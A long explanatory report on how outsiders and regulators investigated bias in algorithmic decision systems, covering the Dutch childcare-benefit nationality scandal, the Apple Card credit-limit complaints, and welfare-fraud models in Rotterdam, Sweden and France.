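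The tax office said that a shared nationality could indicate a close-knit group, and that in its experience such groups were linked to organised abuse. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found nothing in the queries or the internal summaries to support this, and no evidence that the information had ever helped a fraud investigation. Staff ran 213 of these queries between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 alone, and all of them returned nationality whether or not anyone needed it. But the authority also read the minutes of the meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 at which staff decided what to do next, and saw no sign that nationality had influenced those decisions.

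In two cases from 2014, officials went further and retrieved data on every applicant of one nationality. The first case began with income-tax returns rather than childcare claims. Someone had been filing returns for up to 40 people a day, and 120 to 150 people in total, from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. Nearly all the returns claimed false deductions for charitable gifts. An employee told the authority that the suspicion was that someone was abusing Ghanaians, not that Ghanaians were committing the abuse.

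The benefits division responded by searching its records for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since January 2013. The search returned 6,047 people who had applied for childcare benefit, at least 40 times the number originally suspected. (The fine decision gives the number as 6,074, apparently by mistake.) In their summary, the officials found no clear link between nationality and abuse and suggested that location was a more likely explanation.

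What happened to the 6,047 is uncertain. Amnesty International writes that the alert led to an investigation of all of them. The data protection authority established only that officials had retrieved and analysed their data, which it counted as an extra act of supervision. The tax office said it had taken no further steps aimed at Ghanaian applicants, but the authority could not verify this.

In the other case, two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud inquiry had become active again, and the tax office retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014. It judged 246 of them to be a risk and decided to send them what it called a "counter letter". In this case there is evidence of action against named people as well as of a search.

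The authority criticized these two cases more harshly than it did the model, calling it extremely improper that officials had singled out one nationality each time. Because they had done so, it applied the European human rights standard that allows a difference in treatment based on nationality alone only for very weighty reasons.

The fraud team did not use the model to choose cases for its manual investigations, according to the tax office, but it sometimes checked whether many of the parents involved had high risk scores. A parent's citizenship could therefore slightly strengthen a suspicion that the model had not raised.

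### Which practice did the damage?

The model and the group investigations could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros only because of the tax office's recovery rules. According to Amnesty International, the office could demand back everything it had paid if a childcare contract was missing a signature, or if a parent paid their own contribution late or not in full.

The rules hit poorer families hardest, because the state paid up to 96 per cent of their childcare costs. Suppose childcare costs such a family €10,000 a year. The state pays €9,600, and the parents owe €400 but pay only €300. Under the strict rule, they must repay the tax office the full €9,600 because they were €100 short.

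If an official had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000 in total, the tax office automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without investigating what they had intended. These parents could not repay their debt in instalments. The tax office also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

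| Practice | Part played by nationality | Direct effect on parents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Not being Dutch raised the score | A manual check, which could delay payment |
| Group investigations | Officials retrieved all recorded nationalities, and twice searched by one nationality | Extra scrutiny because of a link to a provider or a group |
| Recovery rules | None in the rules themselves | Repayment of the whole benefit, sometimes in one sum |

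A rough calculation suggests that the model cannot account for most of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 3,100 for checking between March 2016 and October 2018, and fewer than 7,000 even if it had run at that rate since the start of 2013. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The comparison is loose, because staff may have checked more than 100 applications in some months and not everyone who came forward had a valid claim. Many of the applicants the model selected must also have been Dutch or had their applications approved after the check.

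But selection by the model could lead to a parent's ruin, because the official who did the check could treat a small mistake as fraud and the recovery rules were harsh. Foreign parents were more likely to be selected. If the tax office had removed citizenship from the model in 2013 and changed nothing else, it would have checked a somewhat different set of families, and those who had made a mistake would have faced the same consequences. Softer recovery rules would have spared far more people, though the model would still have discriminated.

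Amnesty calls the model a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. Later accounts in which an algorithm ruined thousands of families omit this qualification.

### Was it racial profiling?

Amnesty's main charge is that the model amounted to racial profiling. It argues that nationality partly defines an ethnic group, so scoring people by citizenship to detect fraud treats them differently because of their ethnicity. It uses a definition from the UN committee on racial discrimination, which covers officials who rely "to any degree" on national or ethnic origin when deciding whom to investigate, even if they don't intend to discriminate.

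Amnesty shared its findings with the Dutch government before publication. One of the government's three objections was that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty was right to dismiss this, because a model that raises the scores of people without Dutch nationality is using nationality. The data protection authority had reached the same conclusion, and the finance minister had already accepted its report.

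The government also noted that the authority had not shown that officials stopped anyone's benefits because of nationality after the model selected them. Amnesty called the point moot, since a higher chance of being checked is itself unequal treatment. That answers the objection on discrimination, but the objection still matters for working out who lost money because of the model, and there is very little evidence about that.

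The third objection was that the model did not process data on race or ethnicity. Amnesty replied that it had never claimed it did, and that citizenship was enough. The findings of the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, give Amnesty less support on this point. The authority found discrimination by nationality but not racial discrimination. It could not establish that the tax office meant to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or that the office's use of nationality foreseeably did so.

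Amnesty and the authority relied on largely the same facts, since Amnesty took its description of the model mainly from the authority's report and did not test the model itself. They disagree about what counts as racial profiling. The authority's narrower conclusion about the model seems safer. The indicator raised the score of a White German but not that of a Dutch citizen of Turkish or Surinamese descent, so it was an imprecise way to single out ethnic minorities, even if many of the people it affected belonged to one.

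Amnesty's argument is stronger for the manual investigations, because a search for everyone with Ghanaian nationality, including Dutch citizens, comes much closer to selecting people by origin. Amnesty also cites a report in Trouw that officials had called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". In an internal email about Bulgarian and Romanian applications, an employee wanted an overview of applications by "ethnicity". The tax office told the authority that the employee had meant nationality.

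Amnesty infers that officials built citizenship into the model because they believed foreigners were more prone to fraud. Another possible explanation is that officials were following the data. The tax office said it had added the indicator based on earlier checks, and it dropped the indicator when the data stopped supporting it. Someone still had to decide that citizenship was acceptable to test, and nobody seems to have asked whether it was lawful.

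### Missing records and a €2.75 million fine

The authority had the power to compel evidence, but some of the records it needed no longer existed. From July 2013 an official had asked for a monthly count of applications by nationality, to spot sudden increases. When the authority asked for the results, the tax office replied that the employee concerned had deleted all the queries because of the EU's new privacy rules. One result survived in another employee's own files. The authority could not determine whether the counts had been monthly, when they stopped or what officials had done with them. The papers behind the original suspicion about the Ghanaian tax returns were also gone.

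On 23 June 2020, three weeks before the authority finished its report, the tax office disclosed another weekly query. It picked out new applications made from internet addresses in certain countries, and the results included nationality. The authority wanted the public to have its findings soon, so it did not investigate this query or extend its inquiry to the rest of the tax office, where the government had by then found other risk models that used nationality.

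In November 2021 the authority fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax office's data, a total of €2.75 million. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens set the amounts as follows:

- €750,000 for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which the tax office had no use for. In May 2018 the system still held two nationalities for 1.4 million people, and the clean-up lasted until June 2020.
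- €1 million for using citizenship in the risk model.
- €1 million for using nationality in the search for organised fraud.

The authority's own guidelines would normally have capped each fine at €750,000. It moved the second and third into a higher band because a public body had discriminated against citizens who depended on it. It also counted the false statements of 2017 against the tax office, saying they had misled the authority and delayed its work. In 2019 the tax office received three extensions on a request for information and still did not answer until the authority issued a formal demand.

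The minister did not dispute the facts and said that the tax office should never have used nationality in this way. The fine was small compared with the compensation. The government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent the tax office had wrongly accused, and by June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of them, a total of at least €570 million. Amnesty objected that the scheme offered everyone the same fixed sum and nothing specifically for discrimination. To claim compensation for discrimination, parents would have to know that the model had selected them and that their citizenship had contributed to the score, but the tax office had never told them either of these things.

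## What did the Apple Card complaints show, and what did the regulator find?

Apple Card customers complained of sex discrimination in November 2019. A state regulator opened an investigation that month and did not find the discrimination they suspected. Dutch officials, by contrast, dismissed parents' complaints for years before inquiries showed that the parents were right.

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched the credit card in the United States that August. Apple designed the app, while Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and how much they could borrow. Customers applied on their phones and could start spending within minutes.

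### Two couples with unequal limits

On 7 November 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where most of what either spouse earns legally belongs to both. He blamed a "black box algorithm". Telford reported in the Washington Post that customer-service staff had repeatedly assured the couple that there was no discrimination and had pointed to the algorithm.

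His wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, wrote four days later in *About the Apple Card* (2019) that she had held credit in the United States for far longer than her husband, had a higher credit score and had never paid late. Staff had told her, "It's just the algorithm."

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied to the tweets, saying his credit limit was ten times his wife's although they had no separate accounts or assets (PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*). A Goldman Sachs spokesman said the algorithm considered only creditworthiness, not gender, age or race (PYMNTS's *Apple, Goldman Cleared Of Unlawful Lending Discrimination Claims*).

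Within days the bank reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It may have found the first limits too low, or it may have wanted to stop the bad publicity, as Jamie Heinemeier Hansson suspected. The manager who promised her the increase had mentioned the tweets and given no real explanation, and she took this as a sign that "rich people nearly always get their way".

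### Why the couples' stories could not prove discrimination

The first difficulty is that the complaints came from people who chose to speak up, so they could suggest bias even if there was none. Suppose 100,000 couples apply to a bank that ignores sex, and in 1,000 of them one spouse gets ten times the other's limit for ordinary reasons. The wife has the lower limit in half of those 1,000 couples. If one in 50 of these wives responds to a tweet about sexism, and none of the husbands with lower limits do, the public will read ten stories, all about women who got less credit than their husbands. Millions of Americans applied for the Apple Card in its first few months, so even a rare pattern would have produced many examples.

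Nobody outside the companies had the applicant data needed to correct for this. A fair comparison needs the credit limits of the women and men who did not complain, and what the bank knew about them.

Spouses can also look very different to a lender. In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services calls it a common misconception that couples who share their finances are entitled to equal credit terms. In some of the couples who complained, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. In most of the couples who complained, the spouses had different credit scores. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's case is harder to explain this way because her score was higher than her husband's. Such differences may still explain it, because there are many kinds of credit score and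 lenders combine them with income, debts and other information.

The card's design also encouraged such comparisons. Many credit cards let an account holder add a spouse as an authorised user without checking the spouse's credit history. The Apple Card did not allow authorised users, so each spouse had to apply and be assessed separately.

Complaints represent some harmed people better than others. Almost everyone who complained to the Department did so because earlier experience had led them to expect better terms. People whom lenders have always refused have less reason to be surprised by another refusal, and probably a smaller audience on Twitter if they complain. But the complaints were enough to prompt an investigation, because they gave the Department a product, a suspected basis for discrimination and a period to examine.

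### What the Department examined

The Department supervises Goldman Sachs Bank USA because the bank has a New York charter, and it also enforces federal and state fair-lending law. It reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, met their representatives and interviewed applicants who had complained. It also obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch until the first complaints.

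The investigators looked for both kinds of unlawful discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. On disparate treatment, they found no policy of giving women lower limits and no evidence that the bank intentionally judged women and men by different standards. On disparate impact, the Department's statisticians ran a regression on the applicants' data and found no violation. The Department concluded that women and men "with equivalent credit characteristics had similar Apple Card application outcomes". It also found that the bank had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its statistical model and to prevent disparate impacts.

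The Department then asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination. The bank explained every decision, citing factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments. These reasons were all lawful, and the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's policy.

The Hanssons were probably not among the 400,000, because they lived in a community-property state and New York is not one. The Department notes that the bank raised the limits of the wives in the two famous cases but does not explain why those limits had been so low. If the bank used the same model across the country, the New York data would still be a good test of it, but they could not show what happened to one couple in another state.

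### How can anyone test for sex bias if the lender may not record sex?

Federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants their sex or race, except on mortgage applications. The Federal Reserve, which used to write these rules, argued that lenders cannot misuse information they do not have. GAO's *Fair Lending*, a study by Congress's audit office, records the objection that the ban also makes it harder for researchers and regulators to detect discrimination.

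Regulators get round this by using a proxy. OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for federal bank examiners, allows them to assign a person's sex or race from other facts when there is no direct record. The obvious proxy for sex is a first name, as the compliance firm Ncontracts explains in describing federal examination procedures. An examination manual from another federal bank regulator, FDIC (2011), lists a "Genderizing Tool" among its job aids.

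The New York investigators presumably did something similar, but the Department does not disclose how it determined applicants' sex. In a car-loan case, though, it said it had estimated borrowers' race and national origin from their surnames and addresses, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor.

Inferring sex from first names would probably not have hidden a large gap in credit limits. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and the method misclassifies a share *e* of each, regardless of their limits. Each group then includes some people of the other sex, so the measured gap shrinks to (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. With 5 per cent of people misclassified, a true gap of $1,000 would appear as $900, which is still easy to detect in a sample of nearly 400,000. The method would matter more if the investigators had to drop people whose names did not indicate a sex, and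 the bank's model treated those people differently.

### Poor explanations and a rushed launch

The Department did criticise how the companies dealt with customers. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they grant a low limit. Customers who were surprised by their limits therefore got no explanation, and the bank made them wait six months before they could appeal. The bank could explain its decisions when the regulator asked, but it had not prepared to explain them to customers.

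The Department blamed this partly on pressure to launch by a particular date. Apple had the right to seek $25 million from Goldman Sachs for every 90 days of delay the bank caused, according to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024).

The companies made three main changes:

- The bank dropped the six-month wait in November 2019, while the complaints were still in the news.
- The Apple Card website began to describe the data behind credit decisions and how applicants could improve their chances.
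- In June 2020 the companies started "Path to Apple Card", which gives some rejected applicants a list of steps, such as paying down debt, that lead to approval. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

The third change was only for people the bank had turned down, so it did not help people like Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, who had a card with a low limit.

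### What the regression could have missed

A regression that controls for credit characteristics can be a sound test and still miss a real inequality. For example, a hypothetical bank might give $10,000 in credit to anyone with a long credit file and $4,000 to anyone with a short one.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Long file, $10,000 limit | 500 | 700 |
| Short file, $4,000 limit | 500 | 300 |
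| Average limit | $7,000 | $8,200 |

The regression would be:

limit = *a* + *b* × (1 if a woman) + *c* × (1 if the file is long)

Here *a* is $4,000, *c* is $6,000 and *b*, the part attributed to sex, is zero. If the length of the file is left out, *b* becomes −$1,200. Both results are correct. The zero shows that the bank treats women and men with similar files alike, and the −$1,200 shows that its rule gives women less on average.

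Now suppose that 200 of the women with short files have spent years helping to pay mortgages held only in their husbands' names, and that they repay their debts as reliably as people with long files. If the bank found a way to count those payments, 700 women would get the higher limit and the gap would disappear. The regression that controls for file length does not reveal this.

Controlling for credit characteristics is the right way to test for disparate treatment, but testing for disparate impact also requires checking whether the criteria themselves are justified. The federal examiners' handbook describes a lender that refuses home loans below $60,000. The policy disproportionately excludes minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of homes in their areas, and the lender then has to justify it. An examiner who compared only applicants seeking loans of the same size would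 miss this disparity.

The Department's published conclusion compares people with equivalent credit characteristics, so it is better evidence about treatment than about impact. Its statisticians may have done more than the report describes, but the Department does not give the average credit limits of women and men before adjustment, list the factors it controlled for, or describe a search for less discriminatory criteria. It also does not report whether women later repaid better than men with the same limits, which would have suggested that the bank was underrating women.

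For a few months, the bank had let some applicants with little or no credit history submit their record of buying Apple devices, and offered those it approved a credit limit of up to $2,500. It ended the experiment after concluding that the purchase data did not make its decisions more accurate.

### The regulator's own doubts about credit scores

The Department wrote that lenders may lawfully base decisions on income, assets and credit history, but that these factors "often reflect the nation's long history of racial and gender discrimination". A lender that considers only these factors can therefore perpetuate old inequalities.

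One of its examples is the payday loan, a small, expensive loan against the borrower's next wages. Payday lenders do not usually tell credit bureaus when a customer repays, but unpaid payday loans often appear in credit reports. Failing to repay can therefore lower a borrower's score, while repaying usually doesn't raise it. The Department also warned that lenders test new models on past lending data, which may contain bias from earlier products. It concluded that both credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed strengthening.

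Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, had likewise placed the complaints in a long history of credit discrimination. The investigation does not contradict that view. It found that the bank had apparently not itself discriminated unlawfully during the months examined.

### A result that nobody outside can recheck

The Department published neither data nor regression results. Withholding applicants' financial records is understandable, but the Department could have released the size of the remaining gap and its margin of error without exposing anyone. Readers cannot tell whether the investigators found no gap or a small one that they judged lawful. An outsider could find the error in ProPublica's COMPAS analysis because the data were public, but a similar error in the Apple Card analysis would probably stay hidden.

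There is still some reason to trust the Department, which was evidently willing to find against banks. Three months after clearing Goldman Sachs, it announced penalties against two banks over car loans, having found that Hispanic and African-American borrowers paid interest rates 0.20 to 0.59 percentage points higher for reasons unrelated to creditworthiness (National Law Review's *DFS Settles with Indirect Auto Lenders to Resolve Fair Lending Violations* (2021)). It did not disclose comparable figures for Goldman Sachs.

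### The harm that federal investigators did find

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer regulator, ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million over the Apple Card. The orders concerned disputed transactions and misleading offers, not sex discrimination. Goldman Sachs had to pay customers $19.8 million and a $45 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*. Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty.

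Four days before the launch, a presentation to Goldman Sachs's board described the system for handling disputes as "not fully ready". A customer who reports a billing error is entitled to an acknowledgement within 30 days and an answer within 90. The CFPB found that the bank sent about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 answers late or not at all between August 2019 and at least December 2021. The bank also wrongly reported hundreds of customers to credit bureaus over sums still in dispute. Apple failed to pass on tens of thousands of disputes to the bank (ABC News' *Apple and Goldman Sachs must pay $89 million for mishandling Apple Card*). Both companies also led customers to expect that Apple devices bought with the card would automatically qualify for interest-free instalments.

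Goldman Sachs neither admitted nor denied the findings. CFPB's *Apple Inc* records that the bureau ended its order against Apple early, in September 2025, after the company had paid its penalty.

These failures were happening during the New York investigation, but the report does not mention billing disputes. The tweets were about how the bank granted credit, so the investigators examined that thoroughly. The billing failures, a better-documented harm than the one alleged in the tweets, continued for at least nine months after the report came out.

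### Could a regulator run the same investigation in 2026?

A federal regulator would now have difficulty with the disparate impact half of the investigation. The federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had referred to disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. The OCC, which supervises national banks, removed it from its examiners' handbook that July.

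The CFPB then issued a final rule on 22 April 2026 stating that the Act does not provide for the effects test, though disparate treatment remains unlawful. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026)). According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the bureau reasons that the Act's ban on discriminating "on the basis of" a trait does not refer to an action's effects.

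Two non-profit groups and two companies sued over the rule in May. The companies, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders find and reduce bias in their credit models (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026)). They have a commercial interest in the outcome, since lenders have less reason to pay for this work if unequal effects no longer create federal legal risk.

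State law still allows both parts of the New York investigation. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that in 2026 the same Department reminded the lenders it regulates that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under the state's human rights law. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The new rule does not change the federal Fair Housing Act, but that law covers housing and home loans, so it would not help with a credit card complaint.

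## What did each kind of access allow outsiders to prove?

New York's investigators could demand the bank's records on every applicant in the state, while the researchers who tested face-analysis software had only the access any customer had. The table compares what outsiders could see and what they proved in the five cases. Its last row adds a sixth, in which journalists obtained a working copy of a welfare-fraud model from the city of Rotterdam.

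| Case | Who held the data | What outsiders could see | Time from first signal to proof | What they proved | Can others recheck it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health score | A hospital that used the score | Inputs, scores, later costs and health | Unclear; data from 2013–15, results in 2019 | A disparity and its mechanism | The method only, on synthetic data |
| COMPAS | Sheriff, county clerk and state prisons | Scores, criminal records, new arrests | Unclear; scores from 2013–14, results in 2016 | A disparity in error rates | Yes |
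| Gender Shades | The researchers | Photographs, the products' answers, the right answers | About nine months from first test to publication | A disparity in error rates | Partly; the products have changed |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The tax office | Scorecards, internal documents, staff testimony | 39 months from the first tip | A breach of law | Partly; the findings are public but the model is not |
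| Apple Card | Goldman Sachs | Applicants' data, credit decisions, bank policies | 16 months from the first tweet | No violation found | No |
| Rotterdam | The city | The model, its code and inputs, but no outcomes | About two years from the first request | A disparity and the traits behind it | Partly; the results are public |

### Causes, disparities and breaches

In the five main cases, only the health-score researchers both measured a disparity and explained it, and they did so without the model's code. They could compare the score with patients' later costs and later illness, which let them trace the gap to the choice to predict cost. The code could have shown them that the program predicted cost, but not that hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones.

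Buolamwini and Gebru knew the correct answer for every photograph, so they could measure errors precisely, but the customer interface did not let them find what caused them. ProPublica had risk scores and records of new arrests but not the questionnaire answers, and years later critics were still arguing about how much of the racial gap came from age.

The access an outsider needs depends on the accusation. The Dutch data protection authority proved a breach of law without measuring error rates. A scorecard showed that the model used citizenship, and the tax office could not justify this. To show that a neutral rule burdens one group, however, an outsider needs results for many people.

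A court might not require outsiders to measure a disparity. In February 2020 the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that pooled public bodies' data to flag possible welfare fraud. The court held that SyRI violated the right to private and family life and noted a risk that the system would make links based on bias, as OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts.

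Complaints helped start both the Dutch and the Apple Card investigations by showing investigators where to look, but investigators could not tell from complaints alone how large the problem was or which suspicions an inquiry would confirm.

Compulsory powers mattered most when a voluntary answer had been false, as the Dutch tax office's was. A researcher given the same denial would probably have needed a leak to disprove it. But regulators' findings can be hard to check, as in the Apple Card case.

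A single case of each kind of access is weak evidence, because the cases also differed in their investigators, laws and subjects. Two investigations by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports allow a closer comparison. It asked similar questions about welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Sweden, but obtained the model without the outcomes in Rotterdam and the outcomes without the model in Sweden.

### How journalists got hold of Rotterdam's model

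About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them by their risk of breaking the rules, using a model that the consultancy Accenture helped build. The model turned 315 pieces of information about a person into a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year on average. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes. Small errors could cost people part or all of their benefits.

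Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. The city of Rotterdam first released the code used to train its model, a list of the model's variables and their relative importance, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After months of sometimes contentious negotiation, it handed over the trained model, a file the journalists could run on their own computers.

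The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable. The reporters found the data behind the charts in the page's source code. It covered roughly 12,700 people but did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam said the disclosure "should not have happened" and asked the team to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the team decided to keep the data for its analysis and delete it after publication.

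### Changing one trait at a time

The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether they are female, that leads to a number. Each new tree is built to correct the mistakes of the ones before it, and the program combines all the numbers into a score. The journalists had the model file, but they had to experiment to find out how being a woman affects the score. They couldn't read the effect directly from the file because it depends on the answers to other questions.

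Lighthouse Reports first compared groups as they stood in the training data, for example the shares of women and men whose scores were in the top tenth. This shows who gets flagged, but it mixes the effect of sex with that of age, language and everything else that differs between the women and the men. The team then made two copies of the data, turned everyone in one copy into a man and everyone in the other into a woman, and ran both copies through the model. If sex made no difference, this equation would hold:

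P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Here *d* is 1 if the model flags the person, *G* is the trait under test and *C* is the person's other characteristics. The idea is the same as in the experiments with fictitious résumés, except that each person serves as their own match.

The main results were these:

- With poor Dutch, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the flagged group as the same people with good Dutch.
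- As women, people were 1.25 times as likely to be in it as the same people as men.
- Age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.
- A copy of the data in which everyone was a migrant mother had more than five times as many flagged people as a copy in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

Parenthood and sex show why the team needed both tests. In the original data, the share of parents in the flagged group was almost 1.7 times their share of the whole. When the team gave everyone in the data one child, the overrepresentation was only 1.09, so most of the original gap came from other characteristics associated with being a parent. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the original data, but almost 0.02 higher when the team changed only sex, so women's other characteristics had partly hidden the effect. An outsider with only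 a file of old scores would have overestimated the effect of parenthood and underestimated that of sex.

Anyone who could send the model enough realistic cases could have run this experiment, so in principle black-box access would have been enough. With the file, the team could run as many cases as it liked without asking the city. The code and training data also revealed facts that queries could not. Only 52 people in the training data (0.4 per cent) were under 27, compared with about 7 per cent of the city's welfare recipients, so the model had very few examples of the people it scored as riskiest. The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged too many people of one sex, age group, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script, but said that other internal checks had found bias it could not remove.

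### What the model file could not show

Rotterdam withheld the labels that recorded whom investigators had caught breaking the rules. Without those labels, the journalists could not calculate a false positive rate or check whether women and men with the same score had been caught at the same rate. A defender of the model could argue that young people, or people with poor Dutch, broke the rules more often, and Lighthouse Reports concedes that it could not test this.

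The labels might not have been conclusive, because they included honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. Many also came from investigations that began with an anonymous tip or a sweep of one group, such as young men in a particular neighbourhood. The city had checked some people at random, but the team did not know which ones.

The training data were also unrepresentative, since about half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent of those the city checked at random. The scores were therefore higher than in the real population. In the copy of the data where everyone was a migrant mother, the model flagged 26 per cent of people at the training data's threshold and nearly 50 per cent at the team's estimate of the real threshold. This makes the comparisons between groups more reliable than the absolute percentages. Some of the altered people were unlikely to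 exist, such as a person over 60 with a small child, but a synthetic dataset gave mostly similar results.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection at predicting violations. If random checks catch 21 people in 100, the model would catch about 32, and the other 68 would be investigated for nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist the journalists consulted, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but a model with this hit rate is a weak basis for searching someone's home.

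Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, so the investigation did not stop it. Government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) mistakenly write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after the journalists' report, though their own table lists it as in service only until 2021.

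van Schie and colleagues also argue that a careful reader of the model's indicators, which a city alderman described in a public letter in 2021, could have identified the biases before anyone used it. They are partly right, since the Rotterdam Court of Audit had already singled out fluency in Dutch as a variable that might discriminate. But a list of indicators would not have revealed that parenthood mattered much less than it seemed to, or that sex mattered more.

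### Sweden released the outcomes but not the model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for checks when they claimed pay for staying at home with a sick child. For three years from October 2021, it refused requests from Lighthouse Reports, at one point withholding figures it had already published in its annual reports. But the independent body that supervises the agency, which had studied the model in 2018, released the dataset the agency had refused to share, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. As with the health score, a second organisation held the records and was willing to share them.

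The data recorded whether the agency had found a mistake in the claims of 6,129 people it investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group was especially valuable because it showed how often women and men made mistakes among people who had not been chosen on suspicion.

Women in the random group made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. Among people who had made no mistake, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as people with a Swedish background.

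The evidence is stronger for women than for people with a foreign background. When the model flagged someone with a foreign background, it was right 1.2 times as often as for someone with a Swedish background, so the agency could defend the model much as Northpointe defended COMPAS. That defence does not work for women, because the model was right slightly less often about them than about men. The journalists could not find out why the model selected so many women, since the agency released neither the code nor the list of inputs.

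Lighthouse Reports also obtained the agency's own fairness test. A group passes the first step if its share of the people selected is less than double its share of the random sample and less than 30 percentage points above it. If women are half the random sample, they can make up almost 80 per cent of those selected, nearly four times as many as the men. Under the agency's procedure, the model would have needed no changes.

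The findings came out in November 2024, and the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry the following June. Its opening letter to the welfare agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse article among the reasons. The agency stopped using the model that summer. A spokesperson said this was to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed to the decision, but does not prove it.

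IMY closed the case in November 2025 because the model was no longer in use. Its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), contains no finding on whether the model had been lawful. The Dutch authority, by contrast, fined the finance minister over an indicator that the tax office had dropped three years earlier.

### France published the code of a newer model

CNAF, the family branch of the French welfare system, calculates more than 13 million risk scores a month. Unemployment, low income and disability benefits each raise a person's score, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. The group and 14 other organisations challenged the algorithm in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, when the challengers expected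 a hearing that spring.

CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports, for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, that it had never audited its model for bias. CNAF says it introduced a new model at the start of 2026 and has set up an ethics committee that includes associations of benefit claimants. On 15 January it published the new model's source code. It had previously refused to disclose the code then in use.

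The lawsuit concerns a decision made while the older model was in use, so the new code does not settle the case. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that it had requested the old version but had not yet received a reply. The plaintiffs have an internal CNAF study from 2025 that covers both models and, they say, acknowledges discriminatory effects. France's human rights ombudsman has also told the court that the algorithm discriminates.

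### The harms that nobody found

Famous cases can show that a certain kind of access is enough to prove a certain kind of harm, but not how often outsiders get that access or what share of harms they find. Harms that nobody detected leave no case to study. If outsiders in some country exposed ten harmful algorithms, the ten case studies would read the same whether the country had 20 such algorithms or 1,000.

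Outsiders' requests for access often failed. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam had released its model by the time it published in 2023. In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked public agencies about Fraudcaster, a commercial program for detecting benefit fraud. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that many never answered. Some sent contracts that promised validation tests but resisted releasing the results, calling them proprietary or confidential.

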